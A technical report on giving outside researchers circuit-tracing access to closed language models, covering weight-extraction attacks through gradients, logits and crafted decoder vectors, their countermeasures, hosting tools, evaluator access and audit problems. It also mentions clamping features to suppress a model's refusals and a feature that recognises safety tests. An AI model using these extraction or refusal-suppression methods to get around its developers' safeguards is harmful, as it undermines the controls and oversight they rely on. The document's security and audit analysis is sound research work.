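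Milli and colleagues extended their analysis from linear models to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. As the input changes, such a network's gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, and the resulting jump reveals that neuron's weights. For h neurons, this takes on the order of h log h gradient queries, about d times fewer than with outputs alone. In experiments on handwritten digits, they copied a small image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries instead of 1,000 output queries. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold.

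The proof requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it doesn't cover a language model's MLP block, which normally has more neurons than inputs. In ordinary circuit tracing, the stop-gradient on MLP outputs also prevents this attack. Query-key tracing and neuron circuits need gradients through the block, so they would remove that protection.

In the best-known result on commercial models, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) recovered the final weight matrices of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and without internal access. A model's logits are its final weight matrix times a much shorter vector, so they all lie in a small subspace whose dimension is the model's width. The researchers collected enough logits to find this subspace and, from it, the matrix up to an unknown square transformation.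 They estimated that the same attack on a version of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096. The final normalization forces the logits onto a high-dimensional ellipse, and fitting that ellipse would determine most of the missing transformation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipse for a model of width 64. For a model of width d, the number of queries grows roughly as d³ and the computing time as d⁶, so they consider the method infeasible for production models.

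Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover weights from before the last layer, because of the nonlinearities there. They also list reasons why exact attacks on small ReLU networks don't scale to language models, including attention layers, normalizations and token-only input. An interface for circuit tracing weakens several of these obstacles, because the user sees each layer separately and can write vectors into the model. The failure to recover deeper weights through ordinary interfaces is therefore weak evidence that a circuit-tracing interface would be safe.

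### What the countermeasures stop

Rate limits can stop someone from collecting enough MLP data to train a good copy, but they also stop CLT training. They hardly protect the attention matrices. Training a CLT on Gemma 2 2B takes an estimated billion tokens, about 54,000 times the minimum for the OV regression, and the gradient method fits within the allowance for one graph. Limits work better once a CLT exists and the researcher needs only a few graphs a day, without exported patterns or gradient vectors. Carlini and colleagues note that a user can get around limits with several accounts.

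Admitting only vetted users keeps out strangers, who are the most likely attackers of a public interface. Charnock and colleagues suggest further measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and giving each user only the access their work requires. None of these measures changes what the outputs contain. A vetted researcher who stores hundreds of terabytes of activations also creates a new target for thieves, probably with weaker security than the provider's.

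Rounding the outputs limits the accuracy of any copy, but fitting to many outputs averages out much of the rounding error. If the errors behave like random noise, a hundred times as much data gives about ten times the accuracy. Li and colleagues recovered weights at all three levels of precision they tried, from 14 to 18 bits, and the coarsest sometimes worked best because it made the vectors more varied. Milli and colleagues found that smoothing the gradients made almost no difference in their experiments. Enough noise would stop these attacks, but it would also distort the error terms and edges that the researcher needs.

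Returning only scalars suits circuit tracing better, since a graph needs each edge's strength, not the gradient vector behind it. By the edge formula, someone who knows the source's output vector and the target's encoder vector gets one linear equation from each edge, so reading one layer's summed OV matrix takes at least 5.3 million scalars instead of 2,304 vectors. This slows extraction by a factor of 2,304 but doesn't prevent it unless the provider also withholds the transcoder's vectors. If the outsider trains the CLT, the provider must still return whole vectors as training data.

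Even returning only class labels, with no numbers, doesn't fully protect small networks, because hard-label attacks can recover weights from the class a network chooses. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that existing methods fail on neurons that never switch off, and that a workaround through the next layer recovers only combinations of their weights. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses a similar route through the next layer to recover individual weights that direct methods miss. A circuit-tracing interface couldn't return only class labels, because they don't give edge strengths.

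Contracts can forbid reconstruction, require researchers to delete activations after training and give the provider grounds to sue. They work best on universities and audit firms with reputations to lose. But researchers run the regressions on their own machines, using data that legitimate work also needs, so the provider might see nothing unusual in its logs. A contract also doesn't bind someone who steals the data from the researcher.

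## What existing interfaces offer

At the end of 2026, anyone with a web browser can trace circuits in a few small open-weight models, and a researcher with a good GPU can do it in many more. Commercial APIs to closed models provide far less access than circuit tracing requires.

### Commercial APIs

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, report that the APIs to most widely used language models return at most the model's log-probabilities for a handful of likely next tokens. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite return these, but the Claude and GPT-5 families don't.

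Log-probabilities give a researcher very little to trace. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 10%. The two log-probabilities differ by log(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2.08. The two logits differ by the same amount, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same number. This difference could be a target in an attribution graph, but a researcher can't work out the edges leading to it from its value alone. The researcher also needs activations, a transcoder and a backward pass.

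Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, assess whether a closed model is good enough for each of a set of common research goals. They conclude that it is enough for showing that some behaviour exists, but not for mechanistic interpretability. Even an open-weight model is only sometimes enough for interpretability, since some questions also need the training data or code. Their conclusion about closed models follows almost directly from their definition of a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text.

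Some of the problems they describe would remain even if a company added activations to its API. A commercial product usually adds other components to the language model, such as a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and other tools, so a graph of the model alone might not explain the reply that a customer saw. To trace that reply, the provider would have to run the model on the exact tokens it received, including the hidden ones. Companies also update and retire their models, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users specify an exact version and credibly promises to keep it available. A transcoder fits only one version, so it would no longer be usable once the provider retired that version.

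Anthropic has traced circuits in its own closed models, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no outsider appears to have done so in any company's closed model. Today's public APIs don't allow it, so an outsider would need a private arrangement with the provider. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that lets outsiders trace popular open-weight models, but it doesn't give them access to Claude's internals. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, displays some of Anthropic's published Haiku graphs (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Visitors can view these graphs, but they can't trace a new prompt in Haiku or test a graph by changing its features.

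### NNsight and NDIF

Researchers can run open-weight models on their own hardware, on rented hardware, or through a hosting service. The main tools cover different parts of the pipeline.

| Stage | Commercial APIs | NDIF | circuit-tracer | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | No | Yes | With other software | Done in advance |
| Train and label the transcoder | No | On the researcher's own machines | With other software | Done in advance |
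| Run the prompt | Output only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute the graph | No | With the researcher's own code | Yes | Yes |
| Intervene | No | Yes | Yes | On some models |

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US research service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs. Researchers use it through NNsight, a Python library from the same team. An experiment on NDIF works like this:

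1. The researcher writes code that names points inside the model, such as the output of layer 40, and specifies what to do with the values there.
2. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and what each one depends on. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with an attribution graph.
3. The server inserts these operations into the model's own computation and runs it.
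4. The researcher gets back only the values that the code marked for saving.

In *The Fabric*, NDIF promises that users can examine and modify every step of the computation, and contrasts this with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which allow neither. This access covers the reads and writes that circuit tracing needs. A researcher can record the MLP inputs and outputs at every layer and run constrained patching. Since the code runs on the server, it can also sample token positions before sending any training data back.

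It is unclear whether NDIF supports backward passes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list gradients among the things NNsight can access, but according to *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide from Smithery, they don't work in remote execution. Both could be right if gradients work only when the model runs on the user's own machine. The guide is a weak source and may be out of date, so a researcher should test remote gradients before planning a project around them.

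If remote gradients don't work, a researcher could still compute edges on NDIF with layer-by-layer matrix multiplication or repeated forward passes, because NNsight gives access to the model's parameters as well as its activations.

Running the code next to the model also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with loading a model on a rented computing node, where setup time grows almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF users skip this step because the model is already in memory. Their second comparison was with Petals, an open-source system that spreads a model over many users' computers. Ordinary inference took about as long on both, but interventions were much faster on NDIF because it has to move less data between machines.

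The largest language model that NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists is Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters. This is far beyond the size of any model with a public CLT, and the arithmetic shows why. The model has 126 layers and a residual stream 16,384 numbers wide, so the MLP inputs and outputs for one token take up

2 × 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.3 MB

Activations for a billion tokens would take up 8.3 PB and about 76 days to download at 10 gigabits per second. With 32,768 features per layer, as in the CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, a CLT for this model would have about 4.4 trillion parameters. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have about 135 billion, which a well-funded group could conceivably train. Access to the activations is therefore only a small part of what circuit tracing in a model this large would require.

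NDIF also hosts OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which is a much better starting point because a CLT for it already exists, so the researcher can skip the first two stages. NDIF is free, but only for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. NNsight itself has no such restriction.

The NDIF team wants the same design to be a compromise between open and closed models. In a proposal, NDIF argues that closed models concentrate power and knowledge in a few companies, while open ones leave nobody accountable for the harm they cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues likewise promise full transparency without giving users custody of the parameters in an early version of the NNsight paper. However, a user whose code can read the parameters and save the result can download them. This does no harm when the weights are already public, but a company would have to block it before putting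 a closed model on such a service.

### circuit-tracer's second engine

The circuit-tracer library originally ran only on TransformerLens, which contains its own implementation of each supported model and doesn't support many less common ones. Hanna and colleagues added NNsight as a second engine, which works with language models from the public repository HuggingFace. They warned that the NNsight version was slower and experimental, and that it couldn't move parts of the model out of GPU memory while computing a graph.

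In January 2026, Neuronpedia announced version 0.3.1 of the library, which extended circuit tracing to Google's Gemma 3 models. Users can trace any other model in HuggingFace's Transformers library by writing a short mapping that specifies the location of the model's relevant parts. The release also added dozens of tests for attribution and interventions.

Transcoders are harder to provide than the mapping. The library needs one for every MLP block in the model, and it doesn't train them. To add a new set, a user has to upload the weights with a file that specifies where each transcoder reads and writes, then compute the passages that most activate each feature. In late 2025, the ready-made sets that Hanna and colleagues listed covered models of up to 14 billion parameters.

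They also planned to connect the NNsight engine to NDIF, so that users could compute graphs and run interventions on NDIF's GPUs instead of their own. There seems to be no public demonstration of this. The January release doesn't show that the connection works, since the NNsight engine can run on a user's own machine without NDIF. If the connection works, a researcher without a GPU could carry out the last three stages on any hosted model that has transcoders. Until someone demonstrates the connection, it is safest to assume that using circuit-tracer directly requires a GPU, either the researcher's own or one on a cloud service such as Google Colab.

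### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia has run circuit tracing for its users since May 2025. The user types a prompt, the server runs the model and the transcoder, and the user explores the resulting attribution graph in the browser. Users can also request graphs through an API or upload graphs made elsewhere. A language model labels each feature, and users can group and annotate the nodes, then save and share the result.

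The service has added models slowly. It supported Gemma 2 2B and then Qwen3 4B. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced support for Qwen3 4B along with steering, which lets a user change the strength of features from within the graph. The service added Gemma 3 in January 2026 and attention-aware graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in April. In August, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced the open-source release of the software that now runs the site's circuit tracing and steering, so others can set up a similar service.

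Neuronpedia's users don't have to handle activations or gradients. They receive features, edges and labels, which is all that most people want from circuit tracing. But they depend on the operator's choices. If the transcoder is poor, or has learned the wrong mechanism, they can't train a better one through the website. Because the models are open, a sceptical user can download everything and repeat the calculation, but customers of a similar service for a closed model would have to trust the provider or find some other check.

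### Outside evaluators and the law

Companies give some organisations more access than the public gets, usually to test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. Charnock and colleagues found that these evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and often for days rather than weeks. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

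A week is too short to train a CLT from scratch, even with full access. The estimate for Gemma 2 9B was 3,844 GPU-hours, or 20 days on a server with eight H100s, and that model is far smaller than the ones evaluators test. The evaluators would then still have to label the features. Charnock and colleagues add that a company may keep changing a model during the evaluation, which could leave the evaluators with a transcoder for a version that nobody deploys. In practice, the company would have to train the transcoder itself and provide it with the model, or at least run it for the evaluators.

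Proposals for better access don't describe in enough detail what circuit tracing needs. Bucknall and Trager called for research APIs that would let outsiders inspect and modify a model's internals. The highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose would let evaluators view and change the model's internal states, with full access to activations and gradients. Taken literally, "full access to activations" includes every layer, and the right to change internal states covers interventions. But the gradients in both papers are those used in training, so a company could satisfy either description without supporting the backward passes that circuit tracing needs.

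European rules are no more specific. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify which kinds of access count as appropriate. They match black-box access to best practice, grey-box access to the state of the art, and white-box access to the more innovative category. On that reading, a company could follow the code for most releases without letting external evaluators run a backward pass.

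The AI Act itself goes further. Article 92 allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. In principle, the experts could request what circuit tracing requires, but the article gives other researchers no right to a model's internals.

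### Tracing an open model instead

Someone who can't trace a closed model could use existing tools to trace an open one instead. Applying the results to the closed model would mean assuming that both work the same way, though the open model may be much weaker. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most interpretability research uses models far less capable than the best open ones, which lag behind the best closed ones.

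Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested how well one model's behaviour predicts another's. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they recorded the log-odds, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. They then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed.

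The model that gave "yes" 80% and "no" 10% had log-odds of 2.08. If removing a sentence changes the probabilities to 50% and 40%, the log-odds drop to 0.22, so that sentence contributed 1.86. If two models answer for the same reasons, each sentence should contribute a similar amount in both.

The researchers used r² to measure agreement, which is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The internal measures below come only from open models, because closed models don't expose them.

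| What the comparison covers | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 |
| Effect of removing each sentence | 0.451 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change when a sentence is missing | 0.843 |
| How far that change points toward one answer or the other | 0.201 |
| One model's attention and another model's sentence effects | 0.002 |

The models agreed much more on the answers than on which sentences mattered. For pairs of an open and a closed model, median agreement was 0.669 on answers and 0.404 on sentence effects. Random noise doesn't explain the gap, since repeated measurements put the highest achievable agreement on sentence effects at 0.913 or more. Shuffling the effects gave an agreement of 0.175.

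Part of the gap between "what" and "why", however, comes from pooling questions with different correct answers. Good models tend to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, and this alone makes their log-odds agree across the pooled questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on the log-odds fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, about the same as on sentence effects. When the researchers kept only questions that both models got right, agreement on sentence effects was just over 0.5, higher than on log-odds. The moderate agreement on sentence effects isn't an artefact of pooling, because it stays in roughly the same range however the researchers divide the data.

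In the attention results, the open models attended to almost exactly the same sentences, but attention in one model barely predicted which sentences affected the answer in another. Similar attention patterns in an open model and a closed one would therefore be poor evidence that a circuit in one also exists in the other.

Chlenski and colleagues didn't compare features or attribution graphs, and they caution that removing pieces of the input may be the wrong test for claims about circuits. Their results still bear on such claims, because an attribution graph traces an answer back to individual tokens. If two models rely on different parts of the prompt, a graph of one will probably attribute the other's answer to the wrong tokens. The single-word agreement, which fell to 0.168, may be the more relevant figure. Some of that drop may be noise, since removing one word usually changes very little.

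Agreement on the input wouldn't be enough either, because two models can use the same sentence and process it differently. Many features differ even between two transcoder training runs on the same model, so there is little reason to expect features from different models to match one-to-one. At best, groups of features may play similar roles.

The Dallas example is evidence that a simple circuit can recur in models from different companies. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B all seem to identify Texas before answering Austin, and interventions support this in both open models. But this is a single famous example, and researchers looked for it in the open models because Anthropic had already found it in Haiku. Without the Haiku result, a graph of Gemma would have been only a guess about Haiku.

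A researcher can at least tell when the guess is more likely to be right. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o and checked how often the same sentence in the passage was most influential for both models. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, the sentences matched 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple method that counts shared words. On the other prompts, they matched only 47% of the time. The stand-in's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where the sentences matched.

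It therefore makes sense to run the removal test on both models, with the same prompt, before tracing an open model in place of a closed one. If the API returns log-probabilities, the test takes one request for the full prompt and one for each removed sentence. For the Claude and GPT-5 families, the researcher would have to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With the probabilities in the example, 1,000 repetitions of each prompt would give the log-odds to within about 0.1, so a passage of eight sentences would take 9,000 requests. If the two models rely on different sentences, the open model's graph is a poor guide to the closed one. If they rely on the same sentences, the graph is a hypothesis worth testing, but testing it would require write access to the closed model.

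## Whether a closed-model interface could run the full pipeline

No company's public interface offers write access to a closed model's internals, or the reads and backward passes that have to come before it. A company could still try to build an interface that covers every stage while keeping the weights on its own servers. The argument that this would work has four premises:

- A researcher can express every stage as calls, meaning requests with defined inputs and outputs.
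- The data and computing time are affordable.
- The provider can run the calls on its own systems.
- The outputs reveal no more about the weights than the provider can tolerate.

The premise about leakage is the weakest, and the choices that reduce leakage also make the results harder for an outsider to check.

### The calls

For open models, much of the pipeline already takes the form of calls. In *circuit-tracer*, as Hanna and colleagues describe it, one function takes a model and a prompt and returns an attribution graph. Another takes a prompt and a list of changes, each with a layer, a position, a feature number and a new value, and returns the new logits and feature activations. Both functions assume that the model is on a GPU the user controls. A remote version has to specify what each side sends:

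| Call | The researcher sends | The server returns |
|---|---|---|
| Read activations | Text and a list of sampled positions | MLP inputs and outputs at every layer for those positions |
| Train a transcoder (instead of exporting the activations) | A corpus and training code | The transcoder and its error at each layer |
| Trace a prompt | The exact tokens | Logits, MLP inputs and outputs at every layer and position, and identifiers for the run and the model version |
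| Run a backward pass | The run identifier and a batch of starting vectors, each with a layer and position | Gradients at every MLP output and at the embeddings |
| Run with clamped outputs | The run identifier and new MLP outputs for a range of layers | MLP inputs at later layers, logits and, if wanted, generated text |
| Look up token vectors | A list of tokens | Embedding and unembedding vectors |

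The run identifier lets the server keep the data needed to freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators, which is only about 16 MB for a 100-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B. The backward call applies stop-gradients to the patterns, the denominators and the MLP outputs, and the clamped run reuses the same patterns. Keeping this data between requests also lets the researcher build a graph adaptively.

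The last call returns token vectors, which are weights, so a cautious provider might leave it out and let users specify targets by token name instead. Labelling features needs only the read call.

These calls cover the method that Ameisen and colleagues published, but some extensions, such as query-key tracing, would need further calls. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager listed a more general type of access called custom function insertion, which lets researchers run their own computations on the values inside the model. One such call could replace most of the table and would support methods not yet invented, but the provider would find it much harder to predict what users could extract.

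### Data and compute

Tracing a prompt takes little compute. With ready-made transcoders, a graph for a 14-billion-parameter language model takes a minute or two. Image models can take longer. *DifFRACT* limits each graph to 1,000 backward passes because one pass per feature would be infeasible, and those 1,000 passes take about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU.

Training the transcoder costs far more. The two estimates that Ameisen and colleagues give for Gemma models closely fit a standard rule for training costs:

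arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × transcoder parameters × training tokens

The same rule gives a rough estimate for a much larger model. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. If someone trained a CLT for it with 30 million features and 16 billion tokens, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the CLT would have about 6.9 trillion parameters. Training would take around 370,000 H100 hours, or $1.1 million at $3 an hour. Skipping the multiplications by zero could in principle cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 30, though nobody has shown savings that large at this scale.

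A company that sells access to such a model could afford to train the transcoder, but most academic groups couldn't. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the training cost is paid up front and spread over every graph that uses the transcoder. Sharing one transcoder would therefore be cheaper than training one for each research group. But the company would have to pay again for a new model version unless it could adapt the old transcoder.

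Moving the activations is a bigger problem than computing them. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression. A CLT needs two vectors at each of the 61 layers, so 16 billion tokens would take up about 21 PB at the same rate of compression. Sending that much data over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than six months. Running the model on those tokens would take about 2,500 GPU-hours at the speed Goodfire reached, 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs.

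For a large model, the premise about cost therefore holds only if the training job runs alongside the model and uses the activations as the model produces them. A CLT library from the research group EleutherAI already works this way, according to Draye and colleagues.

### Three ways to divide the work

A provider could send the researcher raw values and leave the rest of the pipeline to them. It could run the researcher's code next to the model, as NDIF does for open models. Or it could train and keep the transcoder itself and return only graphs and steering results, much as Neuronpedia does. The table compares these designs for a 100-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B.

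| Stage | Raw values sent out | Researcher's code at the provider | Provider-owned transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the transcoder | Researcher trains it on exported activations | Researcher's job trains it beside the model | Provider trains it |
| Label features | Researcher scans exported MLP inputs | Researcher's job scans a corpus and returns the top passages | Provider supplies labels and passages |
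| Trace the prompt | About 24 MB of MLP inputs and outputs leave the server | Values stay on the server | Values stay on the server |
| Compute edges | Up to 90 GB of gradients leave | About 225 MB of edge strengths leave | The same matrix leaves, or a pruned graph of a megabyte or so |
| Intervene | Researcher sends new MLP outputs | Researcher's code sets new MLP outputs | Researcher names features and strengths |

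The difference in the row for edges comes from where the decoder vectors are. One backward pass produces a gradient at every layer and position:

26 layers × 100 tokens × 2,304 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 12 MB per target

To get an edge from this gradient, someone has to take its dot product with a feature's decoder vector. If only the researcher has the decoders, the whole gradient has to travel, and 7,500 targets produce 90 GB. Leaving out entries that must be zero, because a target has no sources at later layers or positions, might reduce this to a quarter. If the provider has the decoders, it can take the dot products itself and send one number for each pair of features:

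7,500 × 7,500 × 4 bytes = 225 MB

Edges from error terms and tokens add about 80 MB. The matrix stays the same size however large the model is, but the gradients grow with the model's depth and width. For a model with the dimensions of Kimi K2 Thinking, the gradients would take up about 650 GB.

A researcher who has trained a private CLT could upload the encoder and decoder vectors of the active features with the request and receive the matrix in return. This is feasible because the vectors of 7,500 active features take up about 500 MB, and the matrix takes up 225 MB.

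But this creates a security problem, because the uploaded vectors may not belong to real features. A user could send 2,304 "decoder vectors" for one layer, each with a 1 in a different place and 0 everywhere else, and 2,304 "encoder vectors" of the same form for the next layer. On a one-token prompt, the edges between them would reveal the sum of that layer's OV matrices, just as full gradients would. The request contains fewer vectors than an ordinary graph has features, and the response fits in 21 MB. Returning single numbers instead of gradients therefore gives little protection if the user can choose both the decoder and encoder vectors.

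The provider could require users to register a transcoder in advance and then refer to its features by number. It could also train the transcoder itself from the researcher's code, so the researcher chooses the method but not the individual vectors. Either rule would stop the crude attack but not the slower extraction from ordinary edges. To block that too, the provider has to keep the vectors secret, which prevents researchers from examining the transcoder they are relying on.

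If the provider runs the researcher's code, it has more room to judge what to allow. The lists of operations that NNsight sends to a server can include changes to how gradients flow, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain, and a stop-gradient is one such change. A provider could check the list before running it, refuse any operation that reads parameters, and limit the size of the saved results. These checks would stop someone from simply copying the weights, but it is much harder to recognise an experiment that reconstructs the weights from permitted values.

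### Why serving systems have no backward pass

Companies answer customers' requests with serving engines, programs designed to generate text as quickly and cheaply as possible. The best-known open-source ones are vLLM and SGLang. The large closed-model companies don't publish theirs, but they have the same reasons to leave out anything not needed to generate text.

A backward pass needs values saved from every layer of the forward pass. During generation, an inference engine can discard most of these values as soon as the next operation has used them, keeping only the attention keys and values that later tokens will need. At startup, vLLM runs a trial forward pass to measure how much GPU memory is left for these keys and values. It also records the sequence of GPU operations for common batch sizes so it can replay them with less overhead. These recordings contain no backward operations, and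 a researcher can't easily insert new steps into them.

For short prompts, the main obstacle is software rather than memory. In Gemma 2 2B, the gradients for 256 targets on a 100-token prompt take up only about 118 MB at any one layer, but many of an engine's fast GPU programs have no backward version. With everything frozen, the backward pass consists of multiplications by matrices the server already holds, so engineers could write it by hand. They would have to do this for each model design, whereas PyTorch, the standard library for machine-learning research, works out most backward passes automatically.

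Even reading activations from a serving engine takes work. DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* counts dozens of requests from vLLM users for a way to get internal values out. Goodfire's engineers had to modify SGLang to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long batch, splits long prompts into pieces and divides each layer among eight GPUs, so their software had to match each vector to its token.

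They read the residual stream just after an MLP block, where the GPUs have finished combining their partial results. When a layer is divided in the usual way, the GPUs also combine their results after attention, so both readings a CLT needs from each layer should be available at convenient points.

New tools have made reads and simple writes much easier. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin released in April 2026 through a UK government code account, reads and steers the residual stream in models with up to a trillion parameters. In a test on one GPU, reading one layer slowed vLLM by only about 20%. Lin reports that interp-engine, the software behind Neuronpedia's circuit tracing, is also based on vLLM and can read and write at 34 kinds of points at close to production speed. The announcement doesn't explain how interp-engine handles backward passes.

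The likely solution is to run a separate research copy of the model in software that supports gradients. Companies that train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own outputs, already need something similar. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* describes a common arrangement in which one group of GPUs generates text with vLLM or SGLang, while another computes gradients and sends the updated weights to the first. vLLM (2026) has built-in functions for receiving these updates. A research copy would be simpler to maintain because it would need new weights only when the company releases a new version.

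The copy still takes up hardware that could serve customers. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 2 TB for the weights alone, which would fill 25 GPUs that have 80 GB of memory each. Many researchers could share one copy, as they do on NDIF, so the cost per experiment depends largely on how much they use it.

### Does the research copy match the deployed model?

Two copies of a model with the same weights can still compute slightly different results because of batch size or number format. A company might also serve customers a compressed version while researchers study the full-precision one. SGLang's *Post-Training Integration* advertises features for keeping training and serving consistent, including a deterministic mode meant to remove any difference between the output probabilities of the training and serving copies. The need for such a mode suggests that the copies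 don't match by default.

Rounding alone probably wouldn't change a graph much, but a compressed model or a different version could. The provider can test for this by running the same tokens through both copies and comparing logits, and it could publish the results.

Without the provider's help, a researcher could roughly check whether the research copy is the same model as the commercial product. The researcher collects replies from the product, runs the same tokens through the copy, and averages the negative log-probability that the copy assigns to each token. If the models are the same, this average should be close to the entropy of the copy's predictions, which is the expected value for text sampled from the copy. A clearly higher average would suggest a different model. The check works only if the researcher knows the product's sampling settings and any hidden system prompt. It would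 also miss small differences, and two quite different models could pass by coincidence.

### The provider's objections

Security is the most serious objection. Besides the risk of leaked weights, a user could clamp features to suppress the ones behind a model's refusals, then read the text it generates without them. The provider could return only logits and feature activations, or filter the text, but some safety research studies what a model would write with those features suppressed.

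Charnock and colleagues, who argue for more access, concede that white-box access carries the greatest security risk of the levels they consider. They also worry that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally transfer know-how between them. They think a provider can reduce these risks by offering access through an API, which keeps the parameters on its servers. This is too optimistic for circuit tracing, because users can infer parameters from what the interface returns.

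The provider also needs staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that the people who could build the necessary safeguards may be busy with other work, and that some companies may have nobody with the right experience. They suggest adopting common standards and appointing one person to deal with evaluators, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail. This would save time on meetings and contracts but little on engineering, since someone still has to maintain the research copy, adapt the calls to each new model and investigate suspicious requests.

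Owning the transcoder would let the provider avoid many of these concerns. The provider trains it once, returns little data and can keep all the vectors secret. The company may also want a transcoder for its own research, which would lower the added cost of outside access.

### Researchers' objections to a provider-owned transcoder

The researchers' main complaint is that they can't audit a transcoder they can't see. Checking that a graph's contributions add up hardly helps, because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder leaves out. Suppose a target feature has a preactivation of 3.0, with 1.2 coming from a feature that recognises safety tests, 1.3 from other features, and 0.5 from error terms. If the provider deletes the safety-test feature, its 1.2 moves into the error terms, which now contribute 1.7. The edges still add up to 3.0, and the researchers see only a larger error, which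 could also come from ordinary poor reconstruction.

A feature can be missing even if the provider doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A CLT trained mostly on typical customer requests may have few features for the unusual situations that interest a safety auditor. The provider also decides how many features to train, how sparse to make them and which labels to show. Michaelov and colleagues similarly complain that companies don't fully explain how they calculate the output probabilities some APIs return today, and an attribution graph depends on many more hidden choices than a probability does.

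The design also ties researchers to one method. Ameisen and colleagues expect better methods than CLTs to emerge, and attention tracing followed their paper within four months. A service that offered only CLT graphs would soon have lacked an important tool. Researchers also learn about a transcoder's mistakes by comparing it with another one. In the software licence example, comparison with a PLT suggested that the CLT had missed something.

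These are good reasons not to treat provider-owned graphs as independent evidence, but the graphs would still be useful. If the server runs interventions honestly, the results come from the original model, and a failed prediction counts against the graph no matter who trained the transcoder. But researchers could test only the features the provider chose to include. For most of them, the alternative is the one Chlenski and colleagues describe, in which academics study small open models and hope their findings carry over.

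### Partial remedies

A provider could let researchers test the transcoder on activations it wasn't trained on. The provider would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the transcoder, so that researchers could detect any later change to the file. Researchers would choose some text, and the server would return the true MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstructions at sampled positions. For 10,000 tokens in Gemma 2 2B, each set of vectors would take about 2.4 GB with the MLP inputs included, or half that for the outputs alone. Isolated positions from the middle of long passages are little use for recovering attention matrices. The sample is also too small to determine the weights of an MLP block, though many such samples combined might be enough.

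The researcher could use this to look for missing features. A deleted safety-test feature would have written in nearly the same direction every time it was active, so averaging the error over passages that resemble safety tests would preserve its contribution, while unrelated errors would tend to cancel out. If the average error on those passages pointed in a direction that it didn't on other text, something relevant would be missing. The test couldn't show whether the provider had removed the feature or the transcoder had never learned it, and it would work only if the server returned the true outputs.

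Published scores would also help if they were broken down by layer and kind of text, not just averaged. They should include intervention tests, since a transcoder can reconstruct MLP outputs well and still predict the effects of changes badly. However, the company would be reporting its own results. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent access matters partly because it prevents developers from disclosing only their best results. They mention a case where OpenAI assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. The assurance had some value, but METR couldn't learn from it how strong those internal results were.

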